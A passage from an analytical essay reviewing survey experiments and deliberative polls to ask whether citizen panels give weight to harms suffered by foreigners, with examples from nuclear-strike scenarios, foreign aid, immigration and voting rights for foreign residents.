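People may approve of a nuclear strike even when they aren't trying to save compatriots. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* describes survey research in the United States and India that found high support for nuclear use by other countries. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* reports a 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, in which respondents supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons but approved of strikes in certain scenarios. Some of the willingness to kill foreigners in these experiments may therefore be a general tolerance of killing in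 war, from which we could learn little about w.

### Why 2 million deaths can feel like 100,000

Paul Slovic and other psychologists think that people judge large disasters mostly by feeling, and that feeling grows much more slowly than the number of victims. They call this psychic numbing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tests the idea with a new version of the Iran story and 2,957 American participants. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and told each participant that a nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. In the versions below, the strike would save all the soldiers:

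| Soldiers saved | Civilians killed | Strike does less harm, counted in compatriots, if w is below | Share choosing the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 100,000 | 0.4 | 50 percent |
| 40,000 | 2 million | 0.02 | 36 percent |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.001 | over 20 percent |
| 100 | 2 million | 0.00005 | over 20 percent |

Many of the fifth of Americans who chose the strike in the last row were probably not weighing the numbers at all, so their choice may not mean that they value one American soldier more than 20,000 Iranian civilians. Across the different levels of American losses, 31.6 percent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 and 27.6 percent chose the one that would kill 2 million, so twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only 4 points.

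Later in the survey, everyone saw both strikes alongside the ground war. Of the roughly 340 people who had first chosen to kill 2 million, about three-quarters switched to killing 100,000, and only 56 stayed with the larger strike. Anyone with a w of 0 would have had no reason to switch, since both strikes saved the same soldiers. Most of these people therefore cared at least slightly about Iranian deaths, but the number of deaths affected their choice only when they could compare the two strikes directly.

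The comparison also raised total support for a nuclear strike among people who had started with the 2-million strike, from 27.6 to 40.0 percent, because many who had preferred the ground war now found the smaller strike acceptable. One called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain." When people who had started with the 100,000 strike saw the same three options, only 32.2 percent chose either strike, so starting with the deadlier one added about 8 points. A panel that hears about a disastrous proposal first may then judge a less disastrous but still bad one too leniently.

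Numbing also affects how people see losses on their own side. Participants were less willing to bomb when it would cut American losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although bombing would save 8,000 soldiers in either case.

Two other findings help in applying these results to peacetime. The researchers asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, to measure how punitive people were. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a strike. Republicans chose strikes about twice as often as Democrats, but among equally punitive people, most of this difference disappeared. In peacetime, when the victims have attacked no one, a desire to punish should matter much less.

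The researchers also told some participants only that the ground war was causing political tension and opposition at home, without mentioning soldiers' deaths. About one in seven still chose the nuclear strike. Of these experiments, this comes closest to trading foreign lives for something less than compatriots' lives, though participants could easily guess that soldiers die in ground wars. A reactor panel would weigh cheaper electricity against a small chance of disaster. I expect fewer people would accept certain foreign deaths for cheaper electricity, but more would accept a small risk of them.

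### Sacrificing one soldier to save three

In *Choosing victims*, Białek, Fugelsang and Friedman (2018) asked Americans to imagine being a NATO general with three Latvian soldiers trapped in a building as an enemy tank approaches. The general can save them by sending one more soldier, either a Latvian or an Estonian, to his death. Participants tended to send the Latvian, and when the trapped soldiers were Estonian, they tended to send an Estonian. If they simply preferred one nationality to the other, they should have sacrificed a member of the nationality they cared about less in both cases.

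In a second experiment, some participants learned the soldiers' birth months instead of their nationalities. They showed no preference for sending a soldier born in the same month as the other three, so the preference for matching nationality wasn't just a habit of matching labels. A third experiment included a version in which the three soldiers were already dead and someone had to finish their mission. Participants then had no clear preference between the nationalities, so they matched nationality only when one soldier would be sacrificed to save others.

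Białek and colleagues conclude that people see members of a nation as interchangeable. They also mention a fairness explanation, that each army owns its soldiers and taking from one country to benefit another seems wrong. Either idea complicates an explanation based on favouritism alone, because nationality can affect whose life people sacrifice even if they value every life equally. The fairness idea would also give people downwind of a reactor some protection, because a Korean who accepts it might think that Koreans should bear the dangers of Korean electricity even if she cares little about Japan.

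That protection may be weak in practice. The participants were Americans with no stake in either country, so the experiment doesn't show that people would sacrifice a compatriot to spare a foreigner. Białek and colleagues expect group interests to prevail when the two sides are in conflict, and the Iran results support this. In two further studies, they found that nationality affected whom people chose to sacrifice, but not whether they thought the sacrifice acceptable. A panel that votes on a single reactor decides whether a risk is acceptable, not who will bear it, so the fairness idea might not occur to its members.

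### Named victims, harm by inaction and national duty

People often give more to one victim with a name and a face than to a larger group of anonymous ones. Kogut and Ritov (2007), in *One of Us*, found that a single identified victim attracted unusual generosity only when he or she was a compatriot. The effect of news coverage seems to depend on the victims' nationality too. Reports of civilian deaths made Americans feel empathy and support more US involvement in a conflict, but only if the victims came from an allied country, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement*.

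This puts the foreign victims of a future disaster at a double disadvantage, because they can't be identified yet and being identified might not help them much. By contrast, the compatriots who would lose from cancelling a reactor are easy to identify, since they include the workers building it.

People also tend to judge harm more lightly when it results from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Many people refused the vaccine even when its risk of death was well below 10 in 10,000. They preferred more deaths from the disease to fewer deaths they had caused.

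Omission bias should have made Americans reluctant to bomb Iran, because continuing the war meant leaving things as they were, but many still chose to bomb. The effect of omission bias on a panel would depend on what the members regard as doing nothing. If they see building a reactor as an act, the bias favours people abroad. But if the reactor is already under construction and they see themselves as merely allowing the work to continue, the bias makes the foreign risk easier to accept.

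Some respondents acted on a preference for compatriots that they found morally problematic, perhaps because they felt the duty to the nation that Baron and colleagues identified. A person can think that 100,000 Iranian deaths are much worse than 20,000 American ones and also think that an American president owes more to American soldiers. If so, her answer reflects her idea of the president's job, and we can't use it to estimate her w.

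### Which of these effects might discussion correct?

People did not discuss the choice with one another in any of these experiments. The closest substitute is *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025), which showed Americans competing messages for and against using nuclear weapons. Most messages had limited effects, and the counterarguments largely removed them. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that legal and moral arguments reduced support much less than a warning that American nuclear use would set a precedent for other countries. That warning still reduced support after people had read the counterarguments.

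The 11-point drop that Carpenter and Montgomery got from one question about ethics might therefore shrink on a panel that hears both sides. The successful argument is that others might use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. It can protect Iranians without persuading anyone to value them more, but only for as long as their safety serves American interests.

I expect discussion to help most with insensitivity to numbers, because people reacted to the death toll as soon as they could compare it with another, but panels would have to test this prediction. Organisers could give half the members one foreign death toll and the other half a toll twenty times larger, then see whether the gap in support between the halves grows after discussion. One panel may not be enough, because if the 471 members of the Korean panel were split in two and support were about 30 percent, a gap of less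 than roughly 8 points could easily be due to chance.

Discussion might also weaken omission bias, since only one member needs to point out that the fallout is the same whether the panel starts a project or lets it continue. But another member may defend the distinction, as many philosophers would. To test this, organisers could describe the same decision to some members as approving a project and to others as declining to stop it, then check whether the wording matters less after the discussion than before.

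Discussion could easily strengthen members' concern for identified compatriots. Everyone in the room is a compatriot, and members will talk about jobs and bills in towns they know. If the briefing covers the foreign victims in a single table of figures, discussion could widen the gap in members' concern for the two groups even as they learn more about both.

I am least optimistic about discounting that comes from a sense of duty to the nation, because more facts about the harm won't change what members think their job is. Discussion could at least bring out the conflict between that duty and the better outcome overall, and some members might conclude that a citizen may vote for the better outcome. But if members' views of which option is best overall shift towards people abroad and their votes don't, the panel has become more concerned about foreigners but no more likely to protect them.

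## What happened when deliberative polls took up the wider world?

Deliberative polls include the discussion that the war experiments lacked. Americans who spent a weekend discussing foreign policy generally became more willing to help people abroad and to work with other countries. Their views shifted most on foreign aid, and this shift coincided with learning how little the United States spends on it. None of these polls included a question about how much danger participants would impose on foreigners for a benefit at home.

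### A weekend in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia poll brought 343 Americans together in January 2003, about two months before the United States invaded Iraq. Their briefing set out four perspectives on America's global priorities, according to Online NewsHour (2003), the website of a public television news programme. They talked in 24 small groups and questioned experts from organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the anti-war group Peace Action. The Bush administration picked its own speaker for the last session, and the organisers paired him with Jimmy Carter's national security adviser.

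Online NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003) lists the statistically significant changes, including these:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Increase spending on foreign aid | 20 percent | 53 percent |
| Deal with problems at home rather than world hunger | 53 percent | 29 percent |
| Deal with problems at home rather than AIDS | 50 percent | 20 percent |
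| High priority: aiding poor countries | 79 percent | 86 percent |
| High priority: protecting human rights | 71 percent | 81 percent |
| High priority: protecting weaker nations | 33 percent | 41 percent |
| High priority: aiding US business interests abroad | 45 percent | 58 percent |

The hunger and AIDS questions are the most informative because participants had to choose between spending more abroad and concentrating on problems at home first. Before the weekend, about half chose to concentrate on home first. Afterwards, fewer than a third did so on the hunger question and a fifth on the AIDS question.

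The priority questions required no such choice, so participants could rate every goal highly, and many apparently moved in that direction. Support for American business abroad rose by 13 points, more than support for poor countries, weaker nations or human rights, though aid to poor countries had less room to rise. Support for fighting terrorism and stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction also rose. Valuing foreigners more, relative to compatriots, would give participants no new reason to care about American profits overseas. They seem more likely to have decided, after a weekend on foreign policy, that foreign policy in general matters.

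Percentages can also make a change look larger than it was. Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004) report in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* that the share calling human rights a high priority rose by 10 percentage points, but the average rating on a 0–10 scale rose only from 7.0 to 7.3.

### Comparing participants with people who stayed at home

All the figures in the table compare participants with their own earlier answers. As the weekend ended, researchers at the University of Maryland put most of the same questions to a separate random sample of Americans who had not deliberated. They surveyed this control group only once and did not ask it about the level of aid spending, so there is no control figure for the rise in support for more aid.

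Participants differed from the control group in other attitudes. Luskin and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. On the importance of fighting poverty, hunger and disease abroad, participants averaged 0.72 after the weekend and the control group 0.64. Participants also disagreed more strongly that the country would be better off if it "just stayed home", averaging 0.85 against the control group's 0.68.

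Deliberation accounts for only part of that second gap. Participants had averaged 0.74 on the question before they came to Philadelphia. If the control group's views did not change in the meantime, about 0.06 of the 0.17 gap already existed, as did more than half of the gap on human rights. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing foreign policy may be more interested in other countries than those who don't.

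The poll's questions about invading Iraq came closest to addressing harm to people abroad. If inspectors found nothing new but the United States still suspected Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, 22 percent of participants would have supported an invasion, compared with 31 percent of the control group. Yet participants were more likely to call Iraq a threat (87 percent, compared with 74 percent of the control group).

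Participants may have been cautious for reasons other than concern for Iraqis, even though fewer Iraqis would die if the more cautious view won. If the inspectors convinced both Washington and the UN Security Council, 77 percent of participants would have supported an invasion, compared with 73 percent of the control group. An invasion with the Security Council's approval could kill as many civilians as one without it. The questions that Brady and colleagues quote mention evidence and the UN but not Iraqi deaths, so the answers are little evidence of how participants would have weighed those deaths.

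### The same discussion online

In a parallel poll, 280 people discussed the same subject over the internet. They met in 15 groups for an hour twice a week, speaking through headsets and queueing for the microphone. The organisers gave computers to those who had none. This poll had a better control group, which answered the questions before and after the discussions. Luskin and colleagues count 219 people in that group, while Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* gives 303.

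In the online poll, the share of participants who gave priority to food and medical help for poor countries rose from 51 to 67 percent, and the share who gave priority to reducing world poverty rose from 50 to 60 percent. Stanford News Service reported that these changes were significant compared with the control group. On a scale for aid spending where 0 means cutting it, 0.5 means keeping it about the same and 1 means increasing it, participants ended at 0.41 and the control group at 0.29.

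But 0.41 is still below the midpoint, so even after four weeks of discussion, more of the online participants wanted to cut aid than to increase it. They had started at 0.31, much lower than the 0.48 in Philadelphia. A panel can become more sympathetic to foreigners and still vote against them if it starts out unsympathetic enough, so recruitment may affect the result as much as discussion does.

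### Did participants only correct a mistake about the budget?

A participant can switch from wanting less foreign aid to wanting more without giving any more weight to harms to people in other countries. If she thinks that 5 dollars of every 100 in the federal budget should go to foreign aid, and believes that 20 do, she will ask for a cut. When she learns that the true figure is about 1 dollar, she will ask for an increase, though she still wants to give 5.

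Many participants could have reasoned like this, since the share who knew the true figure rose by 45 points, the largest gain in knowledge of the weekend. Luskin and colleagues tested how far knowledge explains each change of opinion, using this model:

change in opinion = a + b × knowledge + c × (own starting view − group's starting view)

Knowledge is the share of factual questions about foreign policy that a participant answered correctly at the end. The last term allows for people drifting towards the rest of their small group. For someone who started at her group's average, the Philadelphia estimates imply the following changes on the scale from 0 to 1:

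| Attitude | Change if she got no facts right | Change if she got half right |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing aid spending | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Fighting poverty and suffering abroad | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Protecting human rights abroad | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rejecting the idea of staying home | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Participants answered about half the knowledge questions correctly after the weekend, so the right-hand column describes a typical participant. That person's view on aid spending changed a lot, while the view of someone who had learned nothing would hardly have changed. Knowledge made little difference on the other three attitudes. Learning the correct facts is therefore a good explanation for the rise in support for aid spending, but a weaker one for the shift towards fighting hunger and AIDS.

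The estimates are imprecise, though, and knowledge could plausibly account for more than half of the change on poverty and suffering. In the online poll, it did predict that change. Only one of the factual questions was about the aid budget. Knowledgeable participants also differ from the rest in other ways, such as education, which might make them respond differently to the same arguments.

Learning facts could also have affected the AIDS answers directly. The share who knew that at least 30 percent of adults in the worst-hit African countries had the virus rose from 54 to 68 percent. That may have persuaded some people that the need was greater than they had thought. But this gain in knowledge was much smaller than the one on the aid budget, and opinion shifted almost as much on AIDS as on aid.

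Facts may also need discussion to have any effect. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when organisers of earlier deliberative polls separated information from discussion, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. The 2012 Japanese energy poll appears to be an exception, since opinion had already shifted once participants had the briefing materials. A participant who reads that aid takes 1 percent of the budget may not believe it, or may not see why it matters until another participant explains.

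### Opinion change across 65 survey statements

One poll's results could be due to its experts, its briefing book or its timing. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for a pattern across polls in several countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Three trained coders, who did not know what the researchers hoped to find, rated 65 statements from the questionnaires on a scale from −2 (most nationalistic) to 2 (most cosmopolitan). Cosmopolitan statements treated an issue as global or favoured cooperation with other countries, and nationalistic ones did the opposite. The researchers calculated how far opinion on each statement had moved, so that a rise from 36 to 51 percent counted as +15.

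Participants tended to move towards cosmopolitan statements. The correlation between cosmopolitan content and opinion change was 0.21, so the rating of cosmopolitan content accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in how far opinion moved. The correlation with liberal content was just 0.02, which shows that this was not a general drift to the left.

When the researchers also divided the statements by type, the correlation rose to 0.43 for the 25 that made a claim of fact. They report no notable correlation for the 19 personal opinions or the 21 policy recommendations, although only a strong one could be detected in groups that small. This resembles the Philadelphia result on aid, where people's beliefs about the world seem to have changed more than what they wanted from it. But someone can hold a cosmopolitan belief without any concern for foreigners. For example, a committed nationalist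 could agree with one of the claims of fact, that free trade means more jobs because the country can sell more goods abroad.

The main flaw is the choice of statements. The organisers' website listed only those on which opinion had changed significantly, so Gastil and colleagues could not include the others. If polls asked 40 questions about foreigners, and opinion shifted in favour of foreigners on seven, against them on three and did not change on the other 30, the website would show seven gains out of ten, even though discussion usually made no difference. The study can therefore suggest which way opinion moves when it changes, but not how often it changes, as Gastil and colleagues acknowledge.

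The 2003 poll shows how such a list can mislead. Online NewsHour includes a rise from 65 to 81 percent in support for requiring cars to use less fuel, which suggests that participants became more pro-environment. But Luskin and colleagues' broader index of environmental attitudes, which includes a question about fuel use, fell slightly, from 0.778 to 0.771.

The sample is also small. The correlation of 0.21 across 65 statements has a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.43, and the correlation for the 25 factual claims has one from about 0.04 to 0.71. These ranges are too narrow, because statements from the same poll share participants and experts. The sample also includes American polls from the same series as the Philadelphia one, so it may partly repeat the same evidence.

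### Refugees and aid in America in One Room

A poll in Dallas in September 2019 had a larger control group. According to *America in One Room*, a summary by Helena, the organisation that convened the poll, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters answered the same questionnaires before and after the weekend without taking part.

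| Proposal | All, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of refugees allowed to resettle | 37 to 22 percent | 66 to 34 percent |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 60 to 80 percent | 31 to 66 percent |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying | 45 to 25 percent | 79 to 40 percent |
| Promote democracy and human rights with diplomacy and money | 59 to 72 percent | 43 to 62 percent |

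Helena reports that the control group's views on the issues changed little. The group's score on seven factual questions rose by 1 point, while the participants' score rose by 14. On the most divisive immigration proposals, Fishkin and colleagues found that almost all the shifts remained significant after they subtracted the control group's change. News events that autumn are therefore unlikely to explain the shifts.

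The refugee result is the most encouraging of these, because participants could support the visa proposal, which specified industries that needed workers, for the sake of American farms and restaurants. But refugees would live in the participants' own country, and many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose experiences came up in the discussions.

One proposal did concern people who would stay abroad, calling for aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.7, which was still slightly opposed, and Democrats' went from 7.5 to 7.2, a change that could be due to chance. Republicans had moved more than twice as far on refugees. The aid proposal was part of the immigration agenda, so some of its supporters may have hoped mainly that fewer Central Americans would come.

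Participants supported cooperation on climate more readily than the sacrifices involved. Agreement that countries must cooperate to fight climate change, which Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019) called "mom and apple pie" territory, rose from 80.4 to 92.9 percent. Support for cutting emissions beyond the Paris Agreement rose only from 63 to 68 percent, and opposition to requiring zero-emission cars, trucks and buses grew from 34 to 45 percent. But participants became more supportive of taxes and market incentives to cut emissions, so they weren't rejecting every sacrifice.

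Most of this did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned participants and the control group again in July 2020 and averaged their answers on the 26 most polarised proposals. Participants had moved a long way back towards their original views, and the remaining effects relative to the control group "appear to wash out". The average covers subjects such as taxes and health insurance as well as refugees, so it could hide a lasting change in views on refugees. In Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, organisers of a later national poll on climate said that people go back to their old opinions "to some degree".

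The organisers of the Dallas poll reply that a public consultation needs people's judgment while the arguments are fresh. This is a good reply for a panel that votes on its last afternoon, but it gives less support to the claim that participants had come to care more about foreigners. A change in values should probably last longer than a change in what people happen to have on their minds. Still, these participants went home to a bitter election campaign and then a pandemic, which might have weakened even a real change in values.

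### Pennsylvania in 2025

More recent American polls offer less on this subject. *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters'* (2024), from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes a 2024 poll of 430 first-time voters whose four topics did not include foreign policy. A poll of 175 Pennsylvania voters in June 2025 repeated several of the 2019 questions, but *America in One Room* (2025), from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives only the participants' results, although it mentions a control group of 502.

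This time, about 43 percent wanted to admit fewer refugees both before and after deliberating. With 175 people, the poll could easily have missed a shift of 5 points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the 15-point fall in Dallas. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since one was national and the other came from a single state six years later. Even so, a weekend of discussion does not reliably make people more welcoming to refugees.

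Support for low-skilled visas rose from 25 to 50 percent after participants discussed worker shortages in construction, agriculture and hospitality. A group that grows more supportive of foreign workers but not of refugees may be responding to what foreigners can do for Americans. Support for automatic green cards for foreign graduates fell from 41 to 30 percent after participants weighed competition for jobs and other countries' loss of skilled people. The second concern is a rare example in these polls of an argument about how an American policy would affect people elsewhere.

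Support for promoting democracy and human rights with diplomacy and money rose from 60 to 70 percent, much as in Dallas. But Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab summarises the argument in favour as saying that Americans benefit from countering authoritarian influence. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35 to 69 percent, again after a discussion that combined sympathy for a democracy with deterrence. Among the same people, support for raising defence spending fell from 44 to 29 percent. They were more willing to promise protection than to pay more to provide it, although some thought the country already had the means.

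Polls elsewhere have also moved opinion towards outsiders. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) found that an EU-wide poll in 2009 made participants more liberal on immigration than a control group. However, these participants were deliberating with citizens of other countries.

### Did foreigners come to count for more?

Participants learned facts, and in Philadelphia they also changed their priorities between home and abroad. Neither change requires them to give foreigners more weight. Suppose a dollar does k times as much good in a poor country as at home, and a participant gives a foreigner w times the weight she gives a compatriot. If she wants to do the most weighted good, she will send the dollar abroad when w × k is more than 1. If her w is 0.2 and she thinks k is 3, the product is 0.6 and she keeps the dollar at home. If she learns over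 the weekend that k is 10, the product is 2 and she sends it abroad. Her answer to the hunger question has reversed, but she still counts a foreigner as a fifth of a compatriot.

A poll could rule this out by holding need constant, as the universalism survey did. Organisers could ask participants and a control group that survey's question about two equally well-off strangers, both before and after deliberation. They could also ask what share of the budget should go to aid, to distinguish people who want to give more from those who have only learned how little the country gives.

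A modest rise in w is possible, particularly in 2003, when knowledge did not explain most of the shift on poverty and suffering. But a large or lasting rise is unlikely, given the increased concern for American business, the arguments from national interest and the return to old opinions.

For a panel whose decision might harm people abroad, the most useful finding is that facts change opinions, though they can push either way. Learning the true aid budget made generous aid look cheaper. Learning how many Japanese families live downwind of a reactor would make it look more dangerous, while learning how rarely reactors fail would make it look safer. The Pennsylvania voters also considered nuclear power, and their support for a new generation of plants rose from 65 to 79 percent. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists nuclear waste and high water use as the drawbacks they weighed, and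 does not mention people in other countries.

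## When does deliberation fail to widen concern?

Participants in the American deliberative polls of 2003 and 2019 moved towards policies that help people from other countries, but the Pennsylvania voters of 2025 were as wary of refugees after their weekend of deliberation as before it. Theorists disagree about which result to expect, and experiments in Europe have produced both. Opponents of immigration in Finland softened their views after a day of discussion. Germans who considered giving foreign residents the vote did not become more favourable to the idea, and some students in Geneva turned against it.

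### Two predictions

One prediction is that deliberation widens concern. Panel members can't persuade one another just by saying that a policy suits them. They need reasons that others could accept, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks that finding such reasons requires people to put themselves in one another's place. Simply preferring one's own side should then be hard to defend.

The rival prediction is that a reason persuades people when it fits the values of the community that is deliberating. A panel of Germans would work out which values Germans share, and might become more confident in its existing preference for compatriots.

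Both ideas draw on *The Rule of Reasons. Three Models of Deliberative Democracy* (Forst, 2001), which contrasts a liberal model of democracy, the rule of principles of justice, with a communitarian one, the rule of communal values. Forst was asking what democracy ought to be, and he prefers a third model in which decisions rest on reasons that citizens can justify to one another. Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, objects that Forst's argument relies too heavily on the possibility of consensus. Maier and Bächtiger (2023) turned the first two models into predictions: deliberation should raise support for foreigners' rights under the liberal model, and leave opinions unchanged or harden them under the communitarian one.

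The communitarian prediction is hard to refute, because opinions would also stay the same if the discussion had no effect. The liberal prediction depends on who must be able to accept the reasons members give. If they need only satisfy the other members, then "the reactor will keep our bills down" is good enough, since any South Korean could accept it. It fails only if members think they owe reasons to people in Japan as well. A national panel could therefore argue in a fully principled way and still never consider harms to people abroad.

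### Opponents of immigration in Finland

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that like-minded people tend to push one another to extremes. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) tested this with adults around the Finnish city of Turku. The researchers surveyed them about immigration, excluded those with middling views, and randomly assigned the remaining opponents and supporters either to a like-minded group or to a mixed group with four members from each side.

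In the spring of 2012, 207 people attended a one-day event where they heard a short briefing and talked for a little over three hours in groups of about eight. The briefing covered basic facts, such as how many immigrants Finland has and where they come from, and left out crime, unemployment and stories about individuals. Moderators read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons, and otherwise said little. A control group of 369 people only filled in questionnaires.

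Fourteen questions measured opinion on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). The last column subtracts the change among people in the control group who had started on the same side:

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents among themselves | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
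| Supporters among themselves | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to other opponents, contrary to Sunstein's warning. But opponents in the control group, who had no discussion, softened nearly as much, by 0.50. With only 42 people in the like-minded groups, the 0.17 difference could easily be due to chance. The result is good evidence that opponents need not harden one another's views, but it doesn't establish that talking among themselves made them more tolerant.

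Grönlund and colleagues suggest that people who stayed at home softened their views because answering the survey made them think. Regression to the mean probably contributed too. The researchers picked people for their strong answers to the first questionnaire, and some of those answers would have been stronger than the person's usual view, so later answers would look milder even if nobody had reconsidered. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar narrowing in two online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries. Views consistently converged among people who only answered the surveys, whereas among those who deliberated they sometimes converged and sometimes moved apart.

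Mixed groups had a much clearer effect on opponents. They had started further from the middle, so regression to the mean may explain slightly more of their movement, but hardly most of it. Three weeks later, 34 of the 86 opponents (18 from mixed groups and 16 from like-minded ones) had moved to the favourable half of the scale, while no supporter had moved to the unfavourable half.

The share of questions about immigration that participants answered correctly rose from 43 to 63 percent, by about the same amount in every kind of group, but knowledge did not predict changes of opinion. In the Philadelphia poll, by contrast, knowledge was associated with greater support for aid spending. Opponents moved further if their group happened to include an immigrant. People in mixed groups moved less towards tolerance if they felt that others were interrupting or dominating.

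### Did the Finns care more about immigrants?

People can become more tolerant of immigration without becoming more concerned for immigrants. A Finn might, for example, come to favour immigration only because Finnish hospitals need nurses. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017), in *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*, therefore examined participants' willingness to consider immigrants' point of view. One of their three statements was that the Finnish debate "should primarily consider the viewpoint of Finns", and disagreeing with it counted as empathy.

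On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.58, while the control group's score stayed the same. Each statement had four possible answers, so the rise is equivalent to about one participant in four moving one step on one of the three statements. Opponents in mixed groups gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.47, but their gain was not significantly larger than that of opponents who talked among themselves.

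In a study by Grönlund and colleagues, participants who spent a day discussing immigrants became slightly more willing to consider them, but their general empathy, which included feeling sympathy whenever someone is treated unfairly, did not change. Such a discussion would therefore probably do little to increase concern for people downwind of a reactor. The researchers also point out that the gain could be self-interested, for instance if participants had decided that listening to immigrants would reduce terrorism.

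At the end, each participant was due 90 euros and could donate 5 of them to the Red Cross, either for its work in Finland or for its catastrophe fund, which most Finns would associate with disasters abroad. Half of the supporters of immigration and 28 percent of the opponents gave. Among opponents, 10 of the 44 in mixed groups gave, compared with 14 of the 42 who had talked among themselves. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that mixed groups did more to widen opponents' concern. Of the 24 opponents who gave, 14 chose the catastrophe fund. Someone can evidently want fewer immigrants and still help foreigners abroad, so opposition to immigration is a weak guide to how a person would treat distant strangers.

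A panel can also lose some of the people least sympathetic to foreigners before discussion begins. The researchers had invited 183 people from each side, and 121 supporters came but only 86 opponents. Opponents who dropped out had scored 0.34 on empathy towards immigrants, compared with 0.41 among those who came. A panel that loses such people will look more generous than the country, and its organisers will learn little about how the firmest opponents respond to discussion.

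### Votes for foreign residents in Germany

Discussion has done less to increase support for foreigners' right to vote. In 2020, Maier and Bächtiger asked 286 German citizens whether foreigners who had lived in Germany for at least five years should have that right. Average support was 41 out of 100. The researchers then assigned participants to three groups. The control group read a general text about voting in Germany. The information group read three arguments for the change and three against. The deliberation group read the same six arguments, then read comments that the researchers had written but presented as other participants', and replied to one on each side. Nobody responded to their replies.

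Support in the deliberation group fell by 3.0 points relative to the control group, which could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the groups, such as age and views on national identity, Maier and Bächtiger put the fall at 4.8 points, which is statistically significant. Support in the information group fell by 1.9 points, or 3.4 after adjustment, neither of which is significant. Writing replies therefore added at most a point or two to the effect of reading, too little for a study of this size to detect.

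The fall in support was relative to the control group, which hadn't considered the arguments. The estimates imply that a person who started at the average of 41 would end at about 44 in the control group but stay at about 41 in the deliberation group. The gap was widest among those most opposed at the outset, and above a starting score of about 68, deliberation raised support slightly. Among people who began below 50, 37 percent of the deliberation group became more negative, compared with 24 percent of the control group. Maier and Bächtiger call this clarification, meaning that people found out where they stood and became firmer about it.

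There is only weak evidence that participants thought more deeply. Members of the deliberation group listed about half an argument more on average than the control group, and a word-counting program rated their answers as more complex. But the information group scored about as high on complexity, and anyone who has just read six arguments will find it easier to list some.

Many opponents of letting foreigners vote said that foreigners should become citizens instead. Others would accept foreign voters who had lived in Germany long enough, spoke the language and understood the political system, or who paid taxes and meant to stay. Maier and Bächtiger conclude that participants wanted rights to come with obligations. Yet arguments that named commitment, loyalty or responsibility were about equally common in the deliberation and control groups, at 15 percent of the total. The groups differed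 more in their use of other arguments. Arguments from democracy, such as the unfairness of living in a place without a vote there, made up 10 percent of the deliberation group's arguments and 20 percent of the control group's. Arguments about jobs, taxes and financial independence made up 15 percent of the deliberation group's arguments and 2 percent of the control group's.

These arguments concern who belongs to a country, so a German who would reserve the vote for citizens can still object to exposing Poles to a German accident. The demand that rights come with burdens might even help people abroad, like the idea that Koreans should bear the dangers of Korean electricity, though this is conjecture. Still, the experiment suggests that deliberation won't easily persuade people of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in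 it. If Germans hesitate to give the vote to neighbours who have lived in Germany for five years, they would probably hesitate more over people who have never lived there.

### How the discussion opens

An earlier experiment in Geneva put people in the same room. About 40 percent of the city's adult residents are foreigners who cannot vote in cantonal or national elections. On two evenings in March 2012, 122 students, 44 percent of them foreign citizens, discussed whether foreigners who had lived there legally for eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, gave the students no briefing and no experts. The students talked for about 75 minutes in groups of around ten, with moderators who only managed requests to speak. The moderators opened the discussion in one of three ways:

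| What the moderator asked for at the start | Change in support, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Contributions that argued for foreigners' rights |
|---|---|---|
| A position, with reasons | 0.0 | 13 percent |
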